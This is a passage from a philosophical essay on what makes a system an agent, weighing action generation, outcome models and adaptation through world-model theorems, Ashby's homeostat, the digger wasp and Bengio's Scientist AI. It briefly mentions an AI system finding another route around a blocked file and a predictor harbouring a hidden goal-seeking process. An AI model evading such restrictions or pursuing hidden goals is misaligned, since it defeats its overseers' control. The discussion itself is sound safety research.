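Miehling and colleagues define their three levels of adaptation by two different criteria. The contextual and parametric levels differ in where a change takes place, whereas the reflective level is defined by how a system arrives at the change. A language model could reason its way to a new strategy within a single conversation, so one change can be both contextual and reflective. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds a third place for changes, in external artifacts that the system keeps. A file of notes would be a simple example.

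Changing the weights isn't necessarily a better way to adapt. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024) reports simulations in which a network had to switch between rules for classifying its inputs. After a single error, the network could switch rules if it stored its adjustable values in its ongoing activity, but its performance fell to chance if it relied on local changes to its weights.

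Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adaptation through context and through weight updates in a language model with 9 billion parameters. They gave it sequences of related tasks, such as repairing faulty queries to a single database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks without any record of earlier ones, and on 49.4% with the best method of keeping past attempts in its context. When its weights were also updated by reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 51.6%.

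With past attempts in its context, the model looked fewer things up, but it often skipped checks that the current task needed. Updating the weights helped restore those checks. The two routes therefore seem to complement each other, although most of the gain came from the supposedly lower level. These environments did not change partway through, so the experiment measured how well the model learned about an unfamiliar environment. This is easier than noticing that a familiar one has changed.

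### Evolution, a lifetime or an episode

Adaptation also happens over very different timescales. The scale that MacDermott and colleagues borrow has four kinds of creature, which Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian.

Suppose the cheese moves permanently from right to left. In a Darwinian population whose members inherit a direction, left-turning mice will have more offspring and gradually become the majority, but no individual mouse changes direction. A Skinnerian mouse, which repeats whatever has brought rewards, goes right a few times, finds nothing and tries left. A Popperian mouse tests actions in its head first, so if it saw someone move the cheese, it can go left straight away. A Gregorian creature, such as a person, also uses tools that others have made, especially words, and can read a sign that says where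 the cheese is.

Dennett uses beavers' dam-building as an example of behaviour that evolution designed. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and when Wilsson played recordings of it through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This suggests that beavers follow a routine that suits streams, without working out what the mud will hold back. But if a beaver wants silence, putting mud on a loudspeaker is sensible, so whether the behaviour looks like a misapplied routine depends on which goal we attribute to the beaver.

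Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, criticises Dennett's arrangement of these creatures as floors of a single tower. He points out that Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian merely because it uses information to narrow down which actions to try, which even simple associative learning does. In his view, a Popperian creature has to assess the consequences of an action internally. He also argues that social learning is a separate development rather than a floor above the Popperian one. This affects MacDermott and colleagues' placing of language models on the Gregorian level, because a model's ability to learn from what people tell it doesn't show that it can plan or learn from the results of its own actions.

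Learning during a lifetime isn't always adaptation in the required sense either. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell comes before food, but they did not ring the bell themselves. Godfrey-Smith argues that an animal could learn such patterns while being completely insensitive to the consequences of its own behaviour. Such an animal would adjust to many changes in the world, but not to changes in what its actions do, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

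Miehling and colleagues don't say how quickly a system must adapt. Almost any timescale can qualify if we choose the system to match. A species, for example, adapts over generations even if its members don't. The most sensible requirement seems to be that the system being assessed changes through its own workings while it exists. Evolution then counts as adaptation for the species but not for an individual beaver, and retraining counts for a recommendation service but not for the copy of the model that retraining replaces.

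On this view, adapting within a single episode is enough. A language model that discovers during a conversation that a button only saves drafts, and then buys the ticket elsewhere, has adapted, even if it makes the same mistake in the next conversation. A robotic gripper that needs a thousand attempts to adjust to a worn motor has adapted too. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring such differences in speed by making changes that last for different lengths of time. Speed matters to someone blocking a system's access to a file, because a system that finds another route within minutes calls for different precautions from one that finds it only after it is retrained.

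## Does competent or adaptive behaviour require an outcome model?

The mouse that repeats a successful choice and abandons a failed one adapts without storing anything about the ice. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed much more broadly that all intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting, because a robot can check the world itself instead of an internal model.

Several theorems published since 2024 appear to refute him. They show that if an agent does well enough in a wide enough range of situations, someone could work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. If this held for everything that pursues an objective and adapts, Miehling and colleagues could drop the outcome model from their definition, because the other two conditions would guarantee it.

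### Regret

The theorems measure competence by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, $\pi$ is its policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. On the original ice, the best policy is always to go right, which gets the cheese in 70% of trials. The mouse that repeats its successes gets it in 58%, so its regret is 0.12.

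The stiff-legged mouse has no regret on this floor because it always goes right. If the cheese moves mostly to the left, the best policy still succeeds 70% of the time but the stiff-legged mouse succeeds only 30%, so its regret rises to 0.40. Low regret in a single situation is therefore weak evidence of what a system represents, which is why the theorems require low regret across many situations.

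### Adapting to announced changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment has changed and has to do well without practice. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She has to judge which patients are at risk without experimenting on them first. To judge well, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility.

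The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent's best choice switches. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give a numerical example that we can restate as a bet on whether a train will be late. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In snow, the train is late 70% of the time. A researcher who can control the weather and the railway wants to infer this figure from an expert bettor's choices.

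She announces that it will snow with probability $q$, and that otherwise she will make sure the train is on time. The train will then be late with probability $0.7q$, so the bettor should choose "late" whenever $0.7q$ is more than one half. The researcher varies $q$, sees the bets switch at $q = 5/7$, and calculates

$$P(\text{late} \mid do(\text{snow})) = \frac{1}{2q} = \frac{1}{2 \times 5/7} = 0.7$$

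A similar test in dry weather gives a 10% chance of a late train. Because the researcher set the weather herself, the difference shows that snow causes delays and doesn't merely accompany them.

With enough tests like this, she can reconstruct the whole causal diagram. The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition by working backwards. To control its utility despite every disturbance, an agent must account for what affects the utility, then for what affects those things, and so on. The diagram can include variables the agent never observes.

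If the agent has a little regret, the researcher gets an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. The theorem has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the results vary but not their average. It also doesn't apply if the same decision is best whatever happens, since an agent could then ignore every change.

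Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They used the agents' policies to reconstruct which hidden variable influenced the other and how probable each combination was. They then compared the errors at different levels of regret with those of random guessing. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but the environments are much smaller than a hospital ward.

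The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. Betting that a train will be late, for example, doesn't delay it. The researcher also knows from the start what each bet pays in each case, so the model she recovers describes what makes trains late. It doesn't describe the effects of the bettor's actions, which an outcome model has to represent.

### When actions affect the environment

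In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the theorem to tasks where the agent's actions do affect its environment. In an example from their earlier workshop paper, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The system receives a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler.

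This seems to be just what the outcome model condition needs, but the workshop version of the proof assumes that the researcher already knows what the decision directly affects, and how. She therefore supplies the sprinkler's effect on the grass herself, and learns from the method how likely it is to rain in each month.

Their analysis of tasks with many steps closes much of this gap. They treat the previous action as an ordinary part of the current situation, so the researcher can recover how yesterday's watering affected today's soil. To do this, she needs the best possible policy for every change, including changes to the earlier action. Ceriscioli and Mohan also warn that the effects of actions must stay the same over time. Someone who applied the method to two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation has no effect on the soil, because rain had already saturated it.

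### Succeeding at many different goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, address action outcomes more directly. They keep the environment fixed, vary the agent's goal, and recover the transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A complete set of these probabilities is an outcome model at Pearl's level of intervention.

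They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees which one it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

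The agent also has to be competent at every goal up to depth $n$. Richens and colleagues measure this by a failure rate $d$, which is a relative form of regret:

$$P(\text{success}) \geq (1-d) \times P(\text{success of the best policy})$$

With a failure rate of 0.2, for example, an agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

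$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth $n$ | $d = 0$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Making the goals about four times as long halves the error. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have accurate information in its policy, provided that it maintains that rate on very long goals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by 0.02, so the researcher might not be able to tell the outcome from one that never happens.

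### Extracting a probability from choices

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of an icy floor, and stepping right takes it to the right-hand square with probability 0.75. A researcher wants to estimate this probability from the robot's choices. She tells it to step right from the middle ten times, returning after each attempt, and to reach the right-hand square either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these alternatives, and after that it can't influence the result.

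| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ | Chance of more than $r$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | More than $r$ |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than $r$ |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most $r$ |

A perfect robot switches its choice when $r$ reaches 8. Switching there is best only if the chance of reaching the right-hand square is between about 0.74 and 0.84, so the researcher can estimate this property of the floor fairly precisely without looking inside the robot. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch slightly too early or too late, which would widen it.

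These unusual goals amount to bets on how often an action will work, so the theorem assumes a competence fairly close to the knowledge it is meant to prove. The argument isn't circular, because the robot only has to choose well, not state a probability. But a system could be excellent at booking train tickets and still be very bad at goals like these.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between slipping once and reaching the right-hand square several times in a row. The probability is 0.32 for four successes in a row, 0.25 for a slip and 0.24 for five successes in a row. If the robot prefers four successes to a slip but a slip to five successes, the chance of success must be between about 0.72 and 0.76. This is more like an ordinary decision between a long plan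 of easy steps and a short plan with one hard step.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on an agent that violated their assumptions. They generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained the agent on records of random movement through it. With longer records, the agent could handle deeper goals. At every depth it still failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its policy. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for recovering these probabilities in practice, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

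### Goals that take only one step

A policy for a single goal determines much less. If a mouse on the ice has a well-founded preference for the right, we can infer only that $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is positive, which is true for infinitely many combinations of the floor and cheese probabilities.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent perfectly achieves every goal that concerns only the next moment, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. If the robot's goal is to be on the right-hand square after one step, it only has to know which action is most likely to get it there. It would make the same choice whether stepping right worked 51% or 99% of the time, as long as the other actions worked less often.

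Richens and colleagues correctly conclude that such agents don't need a world model in their sense, which is a set of approximately correct probabilities. But the policy of a robot that steps right when told to go right, and left when told to go left, still reflects which action is better for which result. Miehling and colleagues require only a representation of relationships between actions and outcomes, and a ranking of actions for each outcome might be enough.

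### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to decide between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would contain no information about the floor. Below that limit, randomness makes the estimate worse but doesn't prevent it.

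Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds without the assumption that the agent always sees which state it is in. Suppose thick fog makes every part of the floor look the same, so that the robot never knows where it is. If it wanders at random, it will eventually make its ten attempts from the middle square, and since there is no deadline, wandering is as good as any other method. The robot can achieve its goal without noticing, and the only decision that requires knowledge is the initial choice between the alternatives.

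Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the real floor. If the goal were to have certain observations, and the robot always observed fog, it wouldn't need to know anything about the floor. Goals about the real world are the natural choice for an AI system that books tickets, because the user wants a seat on the train, not just a confirmation page. But the user also wants the seat booked before the train leaves, so the extension may not cover such a system.

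### Competence in patches

Real systems are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any agent that has no memory, makes no random choices and falls short of the best policy. For any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal at which the agent fails more often than that. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth, but their assumption of a bounded failure rate gets harder to satisfy as the conclusion gets more interesting.

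Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. If an agent has a failure rate of at most $d$, which must be below one half, on goals that depend only on that transition, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2d)} + \frac{d}{1-2d}\,P(1-P)$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and a perfect agent, this gives 0.01, compared with 0.10 from the earlier bound. With a failure rate of 0.1 it gives 0.04, and longer goals can't bring the value below 0.03. Their procedure is for certifying an agent and takes the true probability as an input, so whoever runs it must already know how the environment behaves at that point.

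Lu and colleagues note that success at web tasks often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a form. A ticket-booking agent's policy might therefore contain accurate information about the payment button and completely wrong information about the refund page, without any effect on the agent's performance. So even when competence implies an outcome model, the model may cover only what the agent is competent at.

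### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. This matters because the outcome model condition seems to require that the system use its model.

Suppose an engineer who knows the icy floor lists the best answer to each either-or goal, and the robot looks up its answers. A researcher could recover the 0.75 from this robot just as well as from one that calculates. The proof needs only about $n$ goals for each probability, so the list could be quite short. Unlike a table of best actions for a single goal, the list contains information about outcomes, but the information is spread over many rows and nothing in the robot combines it. If the floor became more slippery, someone would have to correct the rows one by one, whereas a robot that stored the probability would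 only have to change one number. The robot with the list satisfies the theorem for this step, but I don't think it has an outcome model in the sense the definition requires.

Broad competence still makes an internal model likely, though the theorem doesn't supply the reason. A list of answers, like a table of best actions, soon becomes too large. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A system that handles most unfamiliar goals must therefore work out its answers, and storing what actions do is an obvious way to make this possible.

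The theorem does more than show that an observer can describe the agent as having a model. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can attribute beliefs and preferences to them that explain those choices. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to do this even for a robot that moves at random. Their method recovers the true probabilities, which can't be recovered from a random robot's movements.

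But it doesn't necessarily recover what the agent believes. A robot that wrongly took the chance of success to be 0.9 would switch its choice when $r$ reached 9 instead of 8. We could treat that switch as evidence of the robot's belief only if we assumed that it has a model and chooses sensibly according to it. An agent could also have an excellent model but plan so badly that its behaviour doesn't reflect the model, so a lack of competence doesn't prove that a system lacks an outcome model.

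### Does slow trial and error escape the argument?

The theorem about many goals has little bearing on adaptation, since it assumes that the effects of actions never change. A frozen policy can meet all its assumptions. The theorem about announced changes does concern adaptation, and Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if pressing a button always turns on a light and a buzzer together, a robot can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether one sets off the other. The robot needs to know this only if someone disconnects the light and it has to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

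But Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only agents that apply what they already know to the changed environment. Many systems adapt by practising in it instead. When someone empties the chest in the game with the coin and the key, the Q-learning program adapts, but only after a period of high regret, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

Suppose a researcher let this program practise in a hundred versions of the game and recorded the final policy from each. She might be able to infer a lot about the game from all the policies together. But the program never had them all at once, and it learned each one by practising in that version. Richens and Everitt make the related point that if a training method produces a low-regret policy after every change, the data from the original and changed environments must together be enough to determine the causal model. A slow learner can therefore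 get information from new data that a fast learner must already have.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a learner doesn't know how two controls and their effects are connected. The best policy is to set one control and leave the other alone, so a learner that always sets both never finds it. A learner that tries every possibility, including leaving controls alone, finds the best policy without ever learning the causal structure, though it needs more attempts.

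Causal knowledge can save a lot of this time. When a change affects one part of the environment, a learner with the right causal model has to update only that part. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect and finds that the one with the correct causal direction adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause.

Fast adaptation is therefore some evidence of an outcome model, and the evidence is stronger when the system had more responses to choose from. The mouse that abandons a failed choice can change direction after a single trial without a model, because there is only one other direction. It is much harder to explain without a model how a system could immediately find the right response among thousands after only being told about a change it has never encountered.

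The theorems support MacDermott and colleagues' view that adaptation already requires a causal model, but only for agents that adapt almost perfectly, without practice, to a very wide range of changes. Miehling and colleagues require only that a system adapt well enough to maintain or improve its performance, which a slow learner can do. A single objective is also enough to meet their action generation condition. Their definition therefore has to keep the outcome model as a separate condition, even though the most capable agents may need one.

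## Systems that meet some conditions and not others

If the three conditions are separate, some systems should meet one or two of them and fail the rest. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. Examples of each are easy to suggest, but some do not fit when examined closely.

| Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation | Example | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A rock that blocks a pipe | Real |
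| Yes | No | No | A thermostat | Real, unless generating actions itself requires a model |
| No | Yes | No | A simulator that predicts what a robot's movements will do | Real |
| No | No | Yes | A spam filter that keeps learning | Dissolves |
| Yes | Yes | No | A route planner with an old map | Real |
| Yes | No | Yes | The homeostat, a machine that changes its own wiring | Real |
| No | Yes | Yes | A simulator that keeps learning from new recordings | Dissolves |
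| Yes | Yes | Yes | A heating controller that learns how a building warms up | Real |

### A thermostat and a heating controller that learns

Miehling and colleagues grade a thermostat as meeting only the condition of action generation. A fixed reflex, such as blinking when something flies towards your eye, is similar. These examples seem a good reason to give up their claim that generating actions depends on an outcome model. On Butlin's stricter account, which requires a history of learning, the thermostat doesn't act at all. But even on that account, the Q-learning program from the game with the key and the chest would meet only the condition of action generation once someone had switched off its learning.

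A heating controller can do the thermostat's job in a very different way. Suppose it predicts the temperature of a room one hour ahead with the equation

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + a\,(T^{\text{out}}_t - T_t) + b\,u_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the temperature of the room, $T^{\text{out}}_t$ is the temperature outside, and $u_t$ is 1 if the boiler is on for that hour and 0 if it is off. The number $a$ measures how quickly the building loses heat, and $b$ is how many degrees the boiler adds in an hour. The controller estimates both from its record of past temperatures.

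Suppose $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 3, the room is at 15 degrees, the outside temperature is 5 degrees, and the occupants want 20 degrees by 7 a.m. The controller predicts 17 degrees after one hour of heating, 18.8 after two and 20.4 after three, so it switches the boiler on at 4 a.m. One night a faulty pump reduces $b$ to 2, and by 7 a.m. the room has reached only 17.7 degrees. The controller compares this with its prediction and lowers its estimate of $b$. It now predicts that heating the room will take seven hours, so on the next night with the same starting temperatures it switches the boiler on at midnight.

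This controller seems to meet all three conditions. It acts toward a target, it represents what switching on the boiler will do, and it changes its behaviour when the boiler's effect changes. Engineers build controllers on this principle, called model predictive control.

The controller can also pass the test that Kenton and colleagues use against the thermostat, in which someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Its estimate of $b$ becomes negative, and it leaves the heater off. But this works only if the programmer allowed $b$ to be negative. If she assumed that $b$ is always positive, the controller cannot represent the change and may keep cooling the room. It would then adapt to a weak pump but not to a reversed heater, so a claim that a system adapts needs to specify which changes it adapts to.

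### The homeostat

The Q-learning program adapts by trial and error, without predicting what its actions will lead to. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a simpler machine that also adapted this way, the homeostat, which he describes in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent the other three a current that depended on how far its magnet had swung from the centre. When someone pushed the magnets, they returned to the centre if the wiring was suitable and swung further and further away if it was not.

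Ashby added a 25-position switch to each unit and took the electrical values for the positions from a table of random numbers. The four switches gave $25^4$, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch kept stepping through its positions until the magnet came back.

In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that its output pushed the magnet the wrong way. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before it reached one that worked. Ashby compares the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If someone connects the ailerons (the flaps that control roll) in reverse, the automatic pilot will make every roll worse "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would make the roll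 worse only until its switches began to move. It would then step through settings until one levelled the plane, if it reached one before the plane crashed.

The homeostat even regained stability after changes Ashby hadn't thought of when he built it. He joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it found a new stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting had depended on the fibre.

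None of this involved foresight. Ashby defined trial and error as a process in which each new trial is no better than the last, "only different". He found something similar in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that beats its hairs to create a current that draws in food. When the biologist Herbert Jennings added red dye particles to the water, the animal bent to one side, briefly reversed the current, contracted into its tube, and eventually broke loose and swam away. *Stentor* is a less certain example than the homeostat because it usually tried these responses in the same order, so it may have been following a fixed routine.

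Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on the homeostat, points out that we can say the machine has learned if we treat its switch settings as parameters that it reorganises. If we treat them as ordinary variables, the whole machine follows one unchanging rule. The second description is a poor reason to deny that the homeostat adapts, and so to exclude it from this category, because it also fits any learner with a fixed learning algorithm.

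Ashby's homeostat has no model of outcomes, because nothing in it represents what a switch position will do before the machine tries it. Conant and Ashby's later theorem about good regulators may seem to show that it does have a model, and they hoped the theorem would tell neurophysiologists what to look for in the brain. But their sense of "model" is broad enough to cover even a robot that always presses "off".

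### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system can have intent even if it can't foresee what its actions will lead to. They compare model-free learners, which lack this foresight, to people acting out of habit, and note that philosophers already accept that habitual actions can be intentional. Their concern is partly legal. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, so a court that refused to attribute intent to software could not apply the law of fraud to it.

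Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan. In the game with the key and the chest, the reward for opening the chest could count as the desire. Training made the program more likely to take the key because doing so led to the reward, and this could count as the belief, though Ashton and Franklin admit that this may be "stretching belief too far".

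They therefore turn to another of Duff's tests. People intend those effects whose absence would, in their own eyes, make the action a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment in programs that store expected values. If the Q-learning program expects 10 points from opening the chest and finds it empty, the difference is

$$R - Q(\text{open chest}) = 0 - 10 = -10$$

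and the program uses this number to lower its estimate. A game in which it had expected nothing would produce no such error.

One could reply that this argument succeeds only by attributing an outcome model to the program. A stored value of 9 for taking the key relates that action to the amount of reward that will follow. Miehling and colleagues require only a representation of "relationships between actions and outcomes", so on this view the Q-learning program has a thin outcome model and meets all three conditions.

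The reply follows the wording of the definition, but the 9 represents only how good the result will be, not what it is. The program would store the same number if the key itself were worth 9 points and opened nothing. If its owner decided she wanted the chest left shut, the number wouldn't help the program work out that it should leave the key alone. It seems better to require that an outcome model represent some result apart from its value. Even if a stored estimate of value counted as an outcome model, the homeostat would still adapt without one, because it stores no expectations of any kind.

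Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free learner cannot predict the consequences of its actions, and that perhaps we can call it intentional only together with the environment that trained it. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat as part of an agent when they include its designers. Ashton and Franklin's concession matters for their argument because, if the intent belongs to the program and its training together, the program running on its own has no intent.

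### Planners with old maps

A car's navigation system with last year's map generates actions and models their outcomes, but it does not adapt that model. It works out where each turn leads, chooses a route, and finds another if the driver misses a turn. If a flood destroys a bridge, it keeps routing the car over the missing bridge. Its satellite receiver may record the car turning back at the same place every morning, but the system does not use that record to correct the map.

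A route planner with a fixed map can model outcomes without adapting, if adaptation means responding to changes in the world. If adaptation means responding to changes in the system's own model, the same planner would count as adaptive. If someone deleted a bridge from its map, it would immediately choose a route that avoids the bridge. Almost any working planner would pass that test, because planning consists of using the model.

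Adlam and colleagues would not deny agency to a route planner just because its map is old. Their three conditions require an agent to build a model of its surroundings, use it to evaluate possible actions and reliably choose the best one. They mention learning agents as a separate category and leave them aside. The agent they have in mind is similar to a robot taxi that scores each route for time, cost and comfort, which it can do whether or not it learns from its mistakes. They are interested in deliberation, and a planner can deliberate well about today's journey if its map is right.

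### What the digger wasp does

The best-known example of an animal that fails to adapt is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Her behaviour looks planned but turns out to be a chain of triggered responses. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour.

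Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times in the 1870s. But Fabre repeated the experiment with another colony of the same species, where the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result with a related species around 1900. The book that was probably the source of the modern story describes the Peckhams' finding in the same paragraph as Fabre's. The engineer Dean Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' finding when he retold the story in 1963, and philosophers then quoted Wooldridge.

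Jane Brockmann ran the most careful version of the experiment, published in 1985, with 31 wasps and 15 positions for the prey. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, and ten stopped repeating it. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The twelve persistent wasps may not support the story, because they may have had no better option, like the mouse that was correct to keep going right. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going in first is part of how they get into position to pull. He also watched a wasp whose caterpillar kept slipping down a steep slope. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, held it above the entrance and braked it with her legs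 while she turned.

*Sphex* as a species is not an example of an animal that never adapts, though such an animal is conceivable. The experiment also doesn't show whether the wasp has an outcome model. A wasp that gives up a failing routine after five attempts might be predicting that another method will work, or might just be trying something different, as the homeostat does.

### Predictors that do not act

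Most weather models and video predictors are passive, so they don't count as outcome models. A simulator that takes a robot's planned movement as input and predicts what the robot will knock over has an outcome model, but it doesn't choose the movements.

Some researchers want to deliberately build far more capable systems of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI, which would explain data with causal theories and answer questions with probabilities. The paper identifies three "pillars" of agency: the range of actions available to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it prefers one outcome to another. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities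 has no such preference, but one that artificially gives a category double weight does.

An obvious objection, which the proposal itself discusses, is that people act on predictions. A question-answering system's answer can change what a government does, so the system might count as an agent that acts through its users. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and that they panic whenever the published forecast of failure is above 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one is published, and that choice sets the bank's chance of failing.

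Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply by distinguishing between predicting an answer's effects and choosing the answer for its effects. Their predictor would represent publishing a forecast as an intervention, and could predict that either forecast about the bank would come true if published. Separate software around the predictor would choose between them, using explicit rules that people can inspect. The predictor would be trained on a fixed set of data, and training would never favour one version of the predictor because of what its answers had caused. Any later record of what happened to the bank could enter only a new training run, as one more fact to explain.

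This reply seems right about what makes an output an action. A thermometer reading can lead someone to light a fire, but the thermometer would have shown the same number if fires cooled rooms. Likewise, in the training of the predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe, a change in how depositors react to forecasts would matter only as evidence about depositors. If accuracy counted as an objective, and every forecast as an action toward it, then a thermometer's readings would be actions too.

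A predictor can become part of a larger system that meets all three conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. The whole loop would generate actions, use an outcome model and adapt, even though the predictor inside it had not changed.

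A general predictor of this kind is still hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for preparing its training data but don't give a finished method. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue that both the share and the factor are small, but they haven't measured either for a real system. They also accept that training could in principle produce a hidden goal-seeking process that doesn't show up in the system's explanations. A system with such a process would no longer be an example of a model without action.

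### A spam filter that keeps learning

A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections seems to adapt without acting. When advertisers change their wording, the filter changes which messages it labels as spam, but its labels, like AlexNet's, needn't affect which message arrives next.

If the email program stopped using the filter's labels and sent every message to the inbox, but users kept marking messages as spam, the filter would go on learning exactly as before. It learns which messages people consider spam, not what effects its own labels have, so it doesn't adapt in the sense the definition requires.

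If the relevant outcome is the filter's training score, the filter could count as adapting, since the score depends on its labels and the filter would learn to label differently if the scoring rule changed. But it would then also be producing labels that tend toward a high score, which meets the condition of action generation, at least on an undemanding reading. Whether or not the training score is the relevant outcome, the filter is not a case of adaptation without action. The simulator that keeps learning from new recordings is not one either, for the same reason, since it updates its predictions about a robot's movements but makes none of the movements.

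### Does adaptation already contain the other two?

These last two examples fail because only a system that already generates actions toward an objective can adapt, that is, maintain its performance when the effects of those actions change. On some readings of the definition, adaptation also requires an outcome model, and each added requirement rules out more combinations of conditions.

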